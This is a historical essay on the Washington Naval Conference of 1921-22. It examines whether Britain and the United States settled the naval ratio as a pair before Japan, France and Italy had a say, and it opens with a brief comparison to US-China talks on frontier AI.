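# Two-power agreements inside multilateral arms control: from Washington 1922 to the US–China AI talks

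## What is a two-power core, and what was signed at Washington in 1922?

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states build, hold or use. Many have dozens of members, who formally consent as equals, but some treaties have been based on a bargain that two members reached before the others had much say. The naval treaty that five states signed at Washington in February 1922 may be an example, with Britain and the United States as the pair. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of a joint American and Soviet draft. The United States and China are now talking about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), and it is unclear whether an understanding between them could bring in other states.

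A two-power core is a pair of states whose agreement comes first and supports a treaty with more members. If no other state joins, the result is an ordinary bilateral treaty. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the report by New Zealand's delegate, describes one such bilateral treaty that came out of Washington. China and Japan settled their quarrel over the Chinese province of Shantung in direct talks, with American and British delegates present but not party to the result. A treaty that all its members negotiate together also lacks a two-power core, because no pair has fixed its terms in advance.

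Distinguishing a two-power core from a three-power core is harder. The historian Tadashi Nakatani writes in the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) that the United States, Britain and Japan all played decisive roles at Washington, since they were the only major naval powers left after the First World War. If he is right, calling the settlement an Anglo-American bargain leaves out Japan, whose consent it needed.

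### Three tests

The best evidence that the two powers settled the terms first would be a dated paper, such as a draft or an exchange of notes, in which they agreed on figures that the other governments had not yet seen. A proposal that one government presented to all the others on the same day counts against a two-power core, as does a figure that changed in talks among three governments. Equal terms for the two powers in the final text prove little, because one may have made an offer in public that the other found tolerable.

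*Could other states change the terms?* Every long negotiation changes something, so it matters which clauses changed. A third state had a real share in setting the terms if it won a different figure for the weapon at the centre of the treaty, and much less if it left the central figures unchanged and accepted a side payment (a concession on another matter, given to secure its agreement). Silence is hard to interpret, because a government that asked for nothing may have been content or may have thought it useless to ask.

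*Did the wider agreement fail when the two disagreed?* A conference that breaks down over a quarrel between the pair, while the other members are ready to sign, is strong evidence for a two-power core, and an agreement that survives such a quarrel is evidence against one. But a three-power core would also fail if two of its members fell out, so to tell the two apart we also need to know what happened when the pair agreed and the third state did not.

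A middle power is a state with real capacity in the field but much less than the two leaders, as France and Italy were in naval terms in 1922. An outside power is a state with no seat in the talks that settle the terms, whether or not it later signs. Japan doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it had a seat and the treaty allowed it three-fifths of the American strength in the largest warships.

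### The naval race and the invitations

After 1918, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during the war. Britain had many warships, but its fleet was ageing, and according to Nakatani its worst prospect was to keep racing the other two and finish third. The competition centred on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

In his opening speech to the conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, said that the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction and had already spent more than $330 million on them (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). By the American count, Japan had seven new ships launched, under construction or with materials assembled, and plans for eight more. According to Salmond, Britain was preparing to build four ships of nearly 50,000 tons each, at about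 £10 million per ship. Salmond added that such ships began to grow obsolete as soon as they were finished, because a rival would build something stronger.

The American government put the financial argument first. Its invitation, which the White House (1921) released on 11 August, called armament spending "an economic burden too heavy to be borne" and said there was no way to halt it unless the powers "most largely concerned" agreed. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that moderate politicians in Japan also accepted naval cuts because an arms race would strain the economy.

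Britain had also been allied with Japan for twenty years under the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, last renewed in 1911. American officials disliked the alliance because it raised the possibility of Britain siding with Japan in a Pacific war. The British government did not want to drop Japan outright, so it looked for a wider arrangement to replace the alliance. Any naval bargain with the United States therefore involved Japan from the start.

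Deciding whom to invite took most of the summer. The U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, a calendar of its correspondence, records that an act of Congress of 12 July authorised the president to invite only Britain and Japan to talks on naval spending. Hughes had already sounded out Britain, France, Italy and Japan on 8 July, and when London asked for a conference on Pacific and Far Eastern questions, he added that subject to his own conference. The British then pressed for a preliminary meeting, at one stage proposing that British, American and Japanese representatives prepare the agenda at Bar Harbor in Maine. Hughes refused. Such a meeting would have let the three countries shape the agenda before anyone else arrived, so his refusal is some evidence against a settlement arranged in advance, though it does not show whether there were private contacts over ship numbers.

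Nine states attended the conference, which ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922:

- the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, which took part in everything;
- Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal, which took part only in the talks on the Pacific and the Far East.

The British Empire counted as one power, although Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India each had its own signature. Hughes justified limiting the naval talks to five powers by saying that these, the principal Allied and Associated Powers of the war, "control in the main the armament of the world". His department gave much the same answer to Spain, which had asked for an invitation, and told Belgium that it could at most join the Far Eastern discussions.

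Hughes's group excluded Germany, as a defeated enemy. It also excluded Soviet Russia, despite its long Pacific coast, and the American government turned down the Far Eastern Republic, a Siberian state aligned with Moscow. Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, protested in July and again in November. In the July note, Chicherin (1921) wrote that Russia's absence would end up "forcing Russia to ignore the decisions reached". This is an outside power's basic objection to terms that others settle. Other governments did not treat the exclusion as a fixed rule in 1922. Germany and Russia were both invited to that year's economic conference at Genoa, according to the list a British minister gave in Hansard's *Genoa Conference*. The League of Nations later invited Moscow to discuss extending the Washington limits to states that had taken no part, and Time reported that the Soviet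 government accepted while still disapproving of the League.

### The Five-Power Treaty

The main naval agreement, usually called the Five-Power Treaty, is the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States. For new construction, it defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches in calibre. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or mount a gun above 16 inches. The treaty also limited each navy's total capital-ship tonnage. Dividing each limit by 105,000 tons, one-fifth of the American or British figure, gives the famous ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

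| State | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Ceiling ÷ 105,000 | Capital ships initially kept | Tonnage initially kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 22 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 221,170 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 182,800 |

The last column does not match the ceilings because the ceilings governed replacement ships. Britain started with nearly 80,000 tons more than the United States. Each could then finish two new ships and scrap some older ones, which would still leave Britain about 33,000 tons ahead. Apart from these new ships, the United States, Britain and Japan could lay down no capital ship until late 1931, while France and Italy could start again in 1927. British and American permitted strength would become equal only in 1942, when Salmond expected each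 country to have fifteen ships and Japan nine.

The cuts were nonetheless real and immediate. Salmond counted thirty American, twenty British and eighteen Japanese ships for disposal, built or unfinished, and none for France or Italy. When Hughes presented the American plan, he said it immediately concerned the British Empire, Japan and the United States, and he left French and Italian tonnage for later. The distribution of the scrapping gives the three-power reading a good deal of support, regardless of what the talks over the ratio may show about who agreed with whom first.

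The treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's share was again three-fifths, but France and Italy had a larger share than in capital ships, about 2.2 to the American and British 5.

The treaty restricted smaller warships much less than capital ships. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. It did not limit the number or total tonnage of destroyers or submarines. Later naval conferences would argue over these three types, known as auxiliary vessels. Hughes had wanted to cap them in the same proportions as capital ships, with 450,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers and similar surface ships for the United States and for Britain and 270,000 for Japan, and separate totals for submarines. The British delegation proposed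 to abolish submarines. When that failed, it refused any limit on the number of ships that could hunt them, because of Britain's experience in the war. Salmond records that Britain had needed at least three thousand craft to meet an average of only nine or ten German submarines operating near its coast at a time.

There were also no limits on aircraft. In their proposal, the Americans had already ruled these out as impracticable, reasoning that commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for naval use.

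Article XIX bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. They promised to build no new fortifications or naval bases in specified Pacific territories and to leave existing defences and repair facilities as they were. Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand and the main islands of Japan were exempt. The article made it harder for any of the three to operate a fleet close to the others, and Nakatani treats it as Japan's compensation for accepting the lower ratio.

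The treaty also affected states outside it. It had no clause allowing them to join, but it barred the five signatories from building warships above its size and gun limits for any other country, and from transferring their own warships to a foreign navy. A government that relied on British or American shipyards therefore had fewer choices under rules it had no part in writing. Each of the five had to report the names, dimensions and building dates of its replacement ships to the others, but the treaty provided for no inspectors.

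Amending the treaty required mutual agreement, but any one member could end it for all five by giving notice, with termination taking effect no earlier than 31 December 1936. Legally, then, Italy could end the treaty just as Britain could. The text doesn't show whether the treaty depended in practice on Britain and the United States, which can be judged only from the later quarrels.

### The Four-Power and Nine-Power Treaties

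The United States, the British Empire, France and Japan had already signed the Four-Power Treaty on 13 December 1921. Its preamble, in *The Pacific Treaty between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, and Japan* (1921), refers to general peace and the signatories' rights in their Pacific islands. They agreed to respect one another's rights there, to take any dispute over those rights to a joint conference, and to consult if an outside state threatened them. The main difference from the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, which the treaty replaced, was that no signatory undertook to fight. The treaty let Britain end the alliance without isolating Japan.

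Japan did not want the treaty to cover its home islands. A supplementary *Agreement between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, and Japan* (1922), from the U.S. Department of State, therefore limited the treaty's coverage, for Japan, to southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the islands Japan held under mandate. A third state thus changed the terms, though on a point that required little concession from the other signatories. Italy had no Pacific islands and did not sign. The Netherlands and Portugal had possessions there but were not made parties to the treaty. They instead received identical notes promising respect for their rights, which appear with the treaty papers in UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States of America* (1921).

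All nine participants signed the *Treaty Between The Nine Powers Concerning China* (1922, The World and Japan Database) on 6 February 1922. The eight foreign powers promised to respect China's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity, and not to seek monopolies or a general superiority of commercial rights in any region of the country. The United States had long favoured this policy of equal opportunity for every nation's trade, known as the Open Door. China agreed not to discriminate unfairly between foreign users of its railways. If a signatory thought that a situation called for the treaty's application, the treaty provided only for "full and frank communication". Historians refer to the order that these three treaties created in the Pacific as the Washington system.

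Unlike the Five-Power Treaty, the treaty on China allowed other states to join. The signatories were to invite any state that had treaty relations with China and a government they recognised. An exchange of notes published by the Swedish Government (1925) confirms that Sweden joined in December 1925, four months after the treaty came into force. Sweden accepted the text as the nine signatories had written it. The recognition requirement remained an obstacle for Soviet Russia, whose government the United States did not recognise until 1933.

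## Did Britain and the United States settle the naval terms between themselves?

Britain and the United States came to the conference willing to accept equal fleets, but they had not agreed on any figures. Hughes and a small American group wrote the 5:5:3 ratio without consulting London. Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister who led the British delegation, endorsed it in public three days after he first heard it, and he and Hughes held to it while Japan asked for more. Japan failed to change the ratio, but it kept a battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped and obtained a freeze on Pacific bases that made three-fifths of the American strength much easier to accept.

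### Britain's decision for parity

British governments had long wanted the strongest navy in the world. By 1921 they had settled for the One Power Standard, a navy at least equal to that of any other single power. The prime ministers of Britain and its dominions affirmed it at their Imperial Conference in London that July. Gamble's *Decline of the Dreadnought* (1993) traces the decision through Cabinet and Admiralty papers. The Cabinet still sought equality by building ships rather than disarming, and on 20 July it authorised four new capital ships to match those that the Americans and Japanese were building.

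Paying for the new ships was harder. Canada's prime minister, Arthur Meighen, refused to contribute to imperial defence because he saw no threat to Canada, and Australia and New Zealand then withdrew their offers. The Admiralty wanted eight new ships in all, at a cost of about £75 million, while a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes was looking for about £100 million in cuts to government spending. By October the Admiralty had conceded that it could not achieve "more than absolute equality" with any other navy.

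That month it also drew up a plan for the conference. Britain and the United States would each have a 3:2 advantage over Japan in capital ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. As Gamble points out, this implied equality between Britain and the United States. It also implied that Japan would have two-thirds of Britain's strength, which was closer to the 70 per cent Japan would demand than to the 60 per cent Hughes would offer. The British had therefore arrived at parity with the United States on their own, but the 60 per cent figure for Japan came from the Americans.

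Nothing in the British preparations suggests a deal with Washington. The Committee of Imperial Defence, the Cabinet's strategic planning body, advised the delegation to let other governments make proposals and then criticise them. On 1 November the Cabinet also allowed Balfour to use a bluff that Winston Churchill had suggested, in which Britain would announce a paper programme of capital ships and offer to give it up if other countries cut theirs. The sixteen capital ships of the American programme of 1916 were an obvious target. Britain would have had little use for this bluff if it had already agreed figures with Hughes.

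Most historians say Britain accepted parity because it lacked money. Gamble adds that ministers had lost faith in the battleship, so equality in capital ships seemed a smaller sacrifice to them than to their admirals. His evidence is strong for David Lloyd George, the prime minister, who told Balfour in November that the treaty would leave Britain and the United States with "powerful, costly, but obsolescent" battle fleets. It is weaker for the Cabinet as a whole, which had approved four new capital ships four months earlier.

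### The proposal of 12 November

Balfour met Hughes the evening before the conference opened. They talked freely about China and the Pacific, but when Balfour asked what Hughes would say about navies the next morning, Hughes declined to tell him. According to *Far Eastern questions* (Capistrano, 2022), a thesis based on British archives, Balfour later confirmed that the plan had not leaked.

Only eleven men had known of Hughes's plan before his speech. He had worked with a small bipartisan group that included Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge. President Harding excluded Admiral William Benson, the former chief of naval operations, who suspected the British of using disarmament to keep the United States in second place. Much of the American navy did not know of the plan either. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wrote after the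 speech that it had surprised many people, "not excluding the American naval clique".

The plan in Harding and Hughes rested on four rules: abandon all capital-ship building, scrap some older ships, base the limits on existing strength, and measure that strength in capital-ship tonnage. After a ten-year halt in construction, replacement ships could bring the American and British totals to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese total to 300,000. The plan listed the ships each country would keep and others to be scrapped, including the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which it described as launched but Japan regarded as finished.

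All the governments at the conference heard these figures on the same day. On the first test, this is strong evidence against a two-power core, at least for the origin of the ratio.

The British replied quickly. On 13 November Balfour's naval advisers reported that they fully agreed with the American list of capital ships to keep, stop and scrap. But they objected to a ten-year halt in building, which they thought would ruin the firms that made guns and armour and lead to a rush of building afterwards. They also wanted extra cruisers to protect trade. Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian member of the delegation, urged acceptance because the Americans could afford to outbuild the British Empire.

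Balfour told the conference on 15 November that Britain agreed "in spirit and principle" and found the proportions between the countries reasonable. Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, who handled naval questions for Japan, spoke next and also accepted the plan in principle, but said that Japan's security might require "a few modifications". He added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to the American or British one. Britain had thus endorsed 60 per cent for Japan before Japan had made its case, so Kato had to bargain with two governments that supported the same number.

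Britain and the United States did not agree on everything. Lloyd George overruled his admirals and accepted the ten-year halt, which he valued because it would stop anyone from making the existing fleets obsolete. By 10 December his Cabinet suspected that British and American naval officers were working together to defeat the halt against both governments' wishes. Beatty denied it. Balfour replied that he had approved the experts' discussions, and that the American navy secretary had told the British First Lord over dinner, soon after the speech, that he already saw problems with the idea. These private Anglo-American contacts took place after Hughes had published his figures, and they did not overturn the halt.

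### Japan asks for 70 per cent

By 16 November the Japanese delegates had told the British privately that they needed a ratio of 10:10:7. Under Hughes's limits this would have given Japan 350,000 tons instead of 300,000, a difference of about one and a half ships of the largest permitted size.

Balfour and Beatty discussed the problem with Hughes before either side took it up with Kato. Hughes said that a lasting agreement depended on Japan's consent, and he wanted to secure that consent before turning to France and Italy. The three agreed that Hughes and Balfour would approach Kato together. This is the clearest case of Britain and the United States coordinating on the ratio before meeting Japan, although the ratio they were defending had already been published.

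Hughes, Balfour and Kato met on 18 November. Hughes defended existing strength as the basis for the ratio, saying that an argument over what each country needed would never end. He said his experts thought this standard entitled Japan to only 50 per cent. Balfour supported him but remarked that the British Empire needed battleships more than the United States did. Kato did not challenge the method but asked to check the American figures.

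The naval experts then argued about what to count. The Americans included unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which favoured the United States because it had fifteen capital ships under construction. The Japanese objected to counting ships that could not yet fight and to excluding the oldest battleships. The Americans raised their estimate of Japan's existing strength from 49 to about 58 per cent of their own, but would not raise it to 70.

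By 28 November Hughes was ready to call a public session and announce that the United States would not change the ratio. The senior British naval expert, Admiral Ernle Chatfield, also considered 60 per cent safe for Japan. On this point Britain and the United States were united against Japan, and the talks could progress only if Kato won some other concession.

### Replacing the Anglo-Japanese Alliance

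Ending Britain's alliance with Japan mattered to the United States partly because, under the 5:5:3 ratio, the British and Japanese fleets together would have outweighed the American fleet eight to five. Parity with Britain was worth much less if Britain might side with Japan in a war. Benson had seen this danger and argued, without success, that France should have the same naval strength as Japan to offset it.

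Balfour had brought a draft treaty to replace the alliance. It committed Britain, Japan and the United States to respect one another's territorial rights in the Pacific region and to consult if an outside power threatened them. Any two could also form a defensive alliance against such a threat, provided they informed the third. Balfour wanted to reassure Japan that it could still count on British help if Russia or Germany returned to the region. He also wanted a text the United States could sign without any military commitment.

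Balfour gave this draft to Hughes on 11 November, the same day he sent it to London and well before Japan had it. Hughes feared the public reaction if it became known that he was discussing a "treaty" with Balfour, so Balfour crossed out the word and wrote "arrangement" throughout. British records show that Kato received the draft on 23 November. The historian Sadao Asada says the Japanese first saw it on 18 November, but Capistrano thinks Asada confused two meetings.

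The exchange settled nothing, even though a dated draft shared by two governments while the third waited is the kind of evidence the first test requires. Hughes gave no opinion on the text for about two weeks. In the meantime Kijuro Shidehara, the Japanese delegate in charge of political questions, rewrote it. He removed the clause that would have let Britain and Japan revive their alliance, to make the draft easier for the Americans to accept. Balfour was relieved and made a few changes of his own on 26 November. Root had prepared an American version, but the British had the impression that he and Lodge preferred the Japanese one. The first text that two governments backed was therefore Anglo-Japanese.

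Hughes then asked for two changes. He wanted the treaty to cover only Pacific islands, which would keep it out of the dispute between China and Japan over Shantung, and he wanted France to join. He told Balfour that some senators hostile to Britain would distrust an arrangement confined to the British Empire and Japan. Including France would make it easier for them to vote for the treaty. Of the remaining countries, only France had both Pacific islands and a navy that the conference would limit, so Hughes thought he could justify inviting only France.

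The evidence that Britain also wanted France included is thin. Capistrano bases this suggestion on a conversation on 18 November, when Maurice Hankey, the British delegation's secretary, raised the possibility with a Japanese diplomat. But Hankey asked only what would happen if France wanted to join, and Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, later called French membership "tolerable if required to secure the adhesion of America". The Japanese diplomat opposed any enlargement at first, but by 2 December Kato said that his delegation was content with it.

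Tokyo confirmed its agreement on 7 December, and that evening the French received a formal approach about the treaty, which the other three powers had been drafting for weeks. The French joined the talks at Hughes's house the next day, and the four delegations agreed on the final wording on 9 December.

Hughes also designed the treaty with the Senate in mind. Its last article ended the Anglo-Japanese Alliance only when all four powers had ratified, so a senator who voted against the treaty would be voting to keep the alliance. Hughes had Lodge read out the text when the conference announced it on 10 December. Lodge had helped to defeat the Treaty of Versailles in the Senate two years earlier, so his support suggested that the Senate was more likely to approve this treaty.

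### The price of 60 per cent

The new Pacific treaty gave Kato one argument for accepting the lower ratio. He set out the rest of his terms when Balfour, with Hughes's consent, called on him on 1 December. Kato said he was convinced of the need for naval limits, but asked how Japan could agree to 60 per cent without appearing to give in to American pressure. Balfour warned him that if the conference failed, Japan would lose the Pacific agreement and the United States would start a building programme that neither Britain nor Japan could match.

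Kato then said that Japan could drop its objections if the United States froze its Pacific fortifications and allowed Japan to keep the *Mutsu*. The ship was already serving with the fleet, and Japanese schoolchildren had given their savings to help pay for it. He mentioned the fortifications at Manila, Guam and Hawaii. Balfour replied that Manila and Guam lay within about 1,400 miles of Japan while Hawaii was nearly 3,400 miles away, and Kato accepted the distinction.

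Hughes disliked the freeze. He proposed instead that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and the other could then end the whole naval agreement. Balfour objected that a quarrel between two countries could then destroy a treaty that also bound others, and persuaded Hughes to take the Japanese proposal to Harding. On 2 December Hughes told Kato that he would consider the freeze only if Japan accepted the ratio and the Pacific treaty, and that the freeze could not cover Hawaii. Kato cabled Tokyo for instructions.

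Britain wanted its own exemption for the new base it planned at Singapore, and since October its defence planners had refused to let any agreement interfere with the base. When a Japanese officer asked Chatfield about British bases on 8 December, Chatfield said that Britain would probably leave Hong Kong as it was but would not include Singapore. The final article froze Hong Kong and British islands east of 110 degrees east, which left out Singapore, about six degrees west of that line.

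Kato had his answer by 12 December. Japan would accept 60 per cent in return for the freeze and the *Mutsu*. Keeping the ship upset the balance in modern battleships, however, because Japan would now have two designed after Jutland, while Britain and the United States had one each. The Americans worked out an exchange:

- Japan would keep the *Mutsu* and scrap the older *Settsu*, for a net gain of 13,600 tons.
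- The United States would finish two more ships from its 1916 programme and scrap two older ones.
- Britain would build two new ships and then scrap four older ones.

This gave Japan the battleship it had demanded and its rivals four more, so the United States and Britain each had three modern ships and Japan had two. It also raised the ceilings by 5 per cent, to the 525,000 and 315,000 tons in the final treaty.

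The British Cabinet was pleased with this part of the bargain, because it would improve Britain's relative position and create work in the shipyards of the Clyde and the Tyne. Balfour asked for ships of 45,000 tons. Hughes refused to go above 35,000, but he agreed to measure tonnage in the British way, which left out fuel and so allowed a slightly larger ship. On 15 December Balfour accepted the whole scheme without waiting for his government's permission. The agreement was still conditional on France and Italy, which had yet to negotiate their own figures.

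The fortification clause took another six weeks to draft. Balfour wanted a map of the frozen area, and he and Hughes together pressed Japan to accept one, but on this point they failed. The Japanese government suspected that the map would somehow harm its interests. Kato replaced it with a written definition, which Balfour amended and Tokyo approved on 30 January 1922.

| Subject | Hughes's proposal | Final terms | Source of the change |
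|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and Japanese ratio | 5 : 5 : 3 | 5 : 5 : 3 | None: Japan gave up its claim to 70 per cent |
| Tonnage ceilings | 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 | 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 | The *Mutsu* exchange |
| The *Mutsu* | Scrap | Keep | Japan |
| Exceptions to the ten-year halt for the three main navies | None | Two ships each for Britain and the United States | Compensation for the *Mutsu* |
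| Pacific bases | No provision | Freeze, with exemptions including Hawaii and Singapore | Japan won the freeze; the Americans and British won those two exemptions |

A strict reading of the second test favours a two-power core. Japan accepted the central ratio unchanged in return for other concessions. Keeping the *Mutsu* was mostly a matter of prestige, because the accompanying exchange of ships left Japan with about the same proportion of the American tonnage as before.

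Japan did not get the Americans to change the ratio, but it got a freeze on bases that substantially changed the ratio's military effect in the western Pacific. This made the freeze much more valuable than an ordinary side concession. With Manila and Guam frozen, American ships would have to fight far from the nearest base that the United States was free to develop. Under those conditions, a Japanese fleet with 60 per cent of American strength could protect Japan better than one with 70 per cent might have done against a navy with a modern base at Guam.

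### The dispute among historians

Historians disagree about who made the settlement, partly because they focus on different treaties. Akira Iriye, in *After Imperialism* (1965), called the conference an American initiative to end the old diplomacy of alliances and territorial deals, with Britain and Japan as reluctant participants. His account fits the naval proposal well, and even Capistrano, who disagrees with much of it, accepts that Hughes took the initiative on 12 November. It fits the Four-Power Treaty less well, because the British drafted that treaty and the Japanese rewrote it before Hughes made his changes.

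Other historians see an Anglo-American combination that imposed a new order on Japan. Balfour's early support for 60 per cent and his meeting with Hughes before they approached Kato are good evidence for this. But if the two countries had combined, the Americans would hardly have needed to surprise the British. A combination also doesn't explain why Balfour took up Kato's case for the freeze with a sceptical Hughes. Balfour had long wanted close relations with the United States, but not at Japan's expense. In 1917 he had proposed a naval defence pact with the Americans, to last for four years after the war, and wanted to include Japan from the start so as not to offend it. President Wilson rejected it.

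In 1978 Chihiro Hosoya described the result as a cooperative system of three powers, the United States, Britain and Japan, with China in a subordinate role. Asada later called it a trilateral relationship supported by a naval agreement and a political one. But both historians mainly wanted to explain later Japanese policy, and neither examined British diplomacy at the conference in much detail. Ian Nish, a historian of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, doubted that anyone had planned a system. He found no such term in the British archives and no sign of a master plan.

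Capistrano tries to fill this gap by presenting Britain as the mediator between Washington and Tokyo. The meetings of late November and early December support him. Balfour and Hankey carried drafts and objections between the Americans and the Japanese, and helped to combine the ratio, the Pacific treaty and the freeze into one bargain. But his sources probably make the British role look larger than it was. The pandemic kept him out of American and Japanese archives, so he relied heavily on Hankey's minutes and on Balfour's reports to the British government. Balfour was also not neutral on the ratio, the main question, because he had backed the American position before he began to mediate.

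The settlement can also be understood through the naval race, in which Britain, the United States and Japan were each building against the other two. Britain had justified its new ships by pointing to American and Japanese construction. An agreement between any two of these countries would therefore have been unsafe while the third kept building. Britain and Japan also both had reason to settle because neither could afford an unlimited contest with the United States.

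For this reason the settlement looks more like a three-power core than a bargain between two, although the three did not have equal influence. Britain and the United States held firm on the ratio against Japan, but they could not implement it without Japan. After the meeting of 2 December, Balfour told Lloyd George that work on naval limits was at a standstill until Japan's percentage was settled. Balfour and Hughes waited ten days for Tokyo's reply.

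## How did Japan, France, Italy and China receive the Washington terms?

The three-power agreement of 15 December 1921 still needed the consent of France and Italy, which had taken no part in the talks. France accepted a low limit on its capital ships within days, but refused comparable limits on its cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Italy was pleased to get the same limit as France. China gained promises about its sovereignty but not control of its tariffs. The French complained most loudly, but discontent probably lasted longer in Japan, where many naval officers never accepted the ratio their minister had agreed to.

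### The quarrel inside the Japanese navy

The Japanese navy had believed since 1907 that it needed 70 per cent of American strength. Asada explains why in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be only about 43 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet with 70 per cent of its strength, but about 67 per cent stronger than one with 60 per cent, which was enough to attack. Japanese intelligence reports suggested that American planners used the same three-to-two rule.

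Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister, had designed the navy's plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but by February 1919 he was telling a parliamentary budget committee that Japan was "simply not up to" a contest with the United States. He had concluded from the First World War that a navy was only as strong as the industry and trade behind it. In July 1921 a special naval committee told him that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent, but he ignored it. The prime minister, Takashi Hara, sent him to Washington because he doubted that a civilian could restrain the navy.

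Asada writes that Kato decided at once that Japan had no choice but to accept Hughes's ratio. Yet his delegation spent four weeks asking for 70 per cent, which is hard to explain unless the request was partly a way to obtain something else. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American commentary, takes this view, calling the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim, the freeze on Pacific bases. The commentary probably overstates how calculated the request was, because some of the officers who argued for 70 per cent clearly meant it.

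The most determined of them was Vice-Admiral Kanji Kato, the delegation's chief naval expert, who was not related to the minister. He drew the opposite lesson from the war. He argued that the United States could manage with a smaller navy in peacetime because its industry could build up its forces after a war had begun, while Japan had to win early with the ships it already had. He also argued that any sovereign country was entitled to an equal navy, an objection that no freeze on bases could have resolved. By that standard, 70 per cent was already a large Japanese concession before the talks had started.

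The two men also disagreed about whether Britain and the United States were acting together. Kanji Kato resented the British delegates' support for the American ratio and warned of "Anglo-American oppression". The minister cabled Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was "a fantasy which has never even occurred to us delegates". He had sat through the meetings with Hughes and Balfour, so his view deserves more weight, but he was defending a bargain he wanted Tokyo to approve.

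Kanji Kato then ordered the telegraph officer, without telling the minister, to send a dissenting message drafted by Captain Nobumasa Suetsugu to the Naval General Staff, which planned operations. It had no effect, because the minister had already won over the government and Fleet Admiral Heihachiro Togo, the navy's most revered officer, through a private channel to his deputy in Tokyo. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, witnesses saw Kanji Kato in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

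Some Japanese newspapers agreed with him. According to the New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921), the Kokumin Shimbun took the low ratio as a sign that the United States planned to threaten Japan later. The Yorozu Choho called naval limitation part of a long-standing scheme for "Anglo-Saxon domination" of Asians.

### What France wanted, and how the conference treated it

France had the world's fourth-largest navy before 1914, ahead of Japan and Italy. During the war it gave up naval building to make arms, while Britain, the United States and Japan built many ships. Hughes's rule of existing strength therefore measured the French fleet at a low point, and French planners wanted to use 1912 to 1914 instead. The historian Joel Blatt repeats a story from the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga about a later attempt to extend the limits to other countries. A Spanish admiral said his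 agreement depended on the year used to measure each fleet. His British counterpart suggested 1921, and the Spaniard suggested 1588, the year of the Armada.

Vice-Admiral Ferdinand de Bon, the French naval expert, brought ambitious instructions. His ministry preferred one tonnage limit for every country, low enough for the poorer ones to reach. If that failed, it wanted France to have the same limit as Japan, at least two-thirds of the British and American figure. In capital ships, the French asked to replace ten battleships over twenty years, a total of 350,000 tons.

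The navy's own building plans were much more modest. A September 1920 programme gave priority to the Mediterranean, because in another war with Germany the French army would need to bring troops from North Africa. France had fewer cruisers than it wanted but about a quarter more battleship strength than Italy, its most likely rival on that route. The naval staff therefore saw "no urgent necessity" for new battleships.

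Aristide Briand, France's prime minister and foreign minister, went to Washington for the opening. On 21 November he told the conference that France needed a large army against Germany unless its wartime allies guaranteed its security. Britain and the United States had promised such a guarantee in 1919, but the promise had lapsed. Briand's speech ended any prospect that the conference would limit armies.

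French complaints about the conference began with the seating. Engvig's *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* describes how Briand found no place at the main table at the opening session and ended up among the British dominions. According to Blatt, the organisers quickly corrected the arrangement. No one has shown that it was more than a blunder, but the French treated it as a symbol of their position.

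Their exclusion from the first naval talks was more serious. For a month from 15 November the three larger naval powers negotiated without France or Italy, as Hughes had announced. When the French protested, Hughes told them, "Fear nothing and wait, France will be satisfied". De Bon had talked to Hughes in November and seen his displeasure at the French demands, and by early December he was warning Paris that the figure of 350,000 tons was in trouble. But the French also believed that Hughes had accepted 280,000 tons, and the figure of 175,000 stunned them when it arrived on 15 December.

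American experts had worked out France's figure of 175,000 tons, and Britain had influenced it. The Americans had first given France the same tonnage as Japan, 315,000. The British objected because they wanted a battle fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. Under the first allotment, those two fleets would have totalled 630,000 tons against Britain's 525,000. With France at 175,000, they totalled 490,000.

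Britain and the United States shaped France's limit before France had seen it, and in Blatt's account, Japan had no part in the calculation. On the first test, the terms for France look much more like the work of a two-power core than the terms for Japan do.

### The letters between Hughes and Briand

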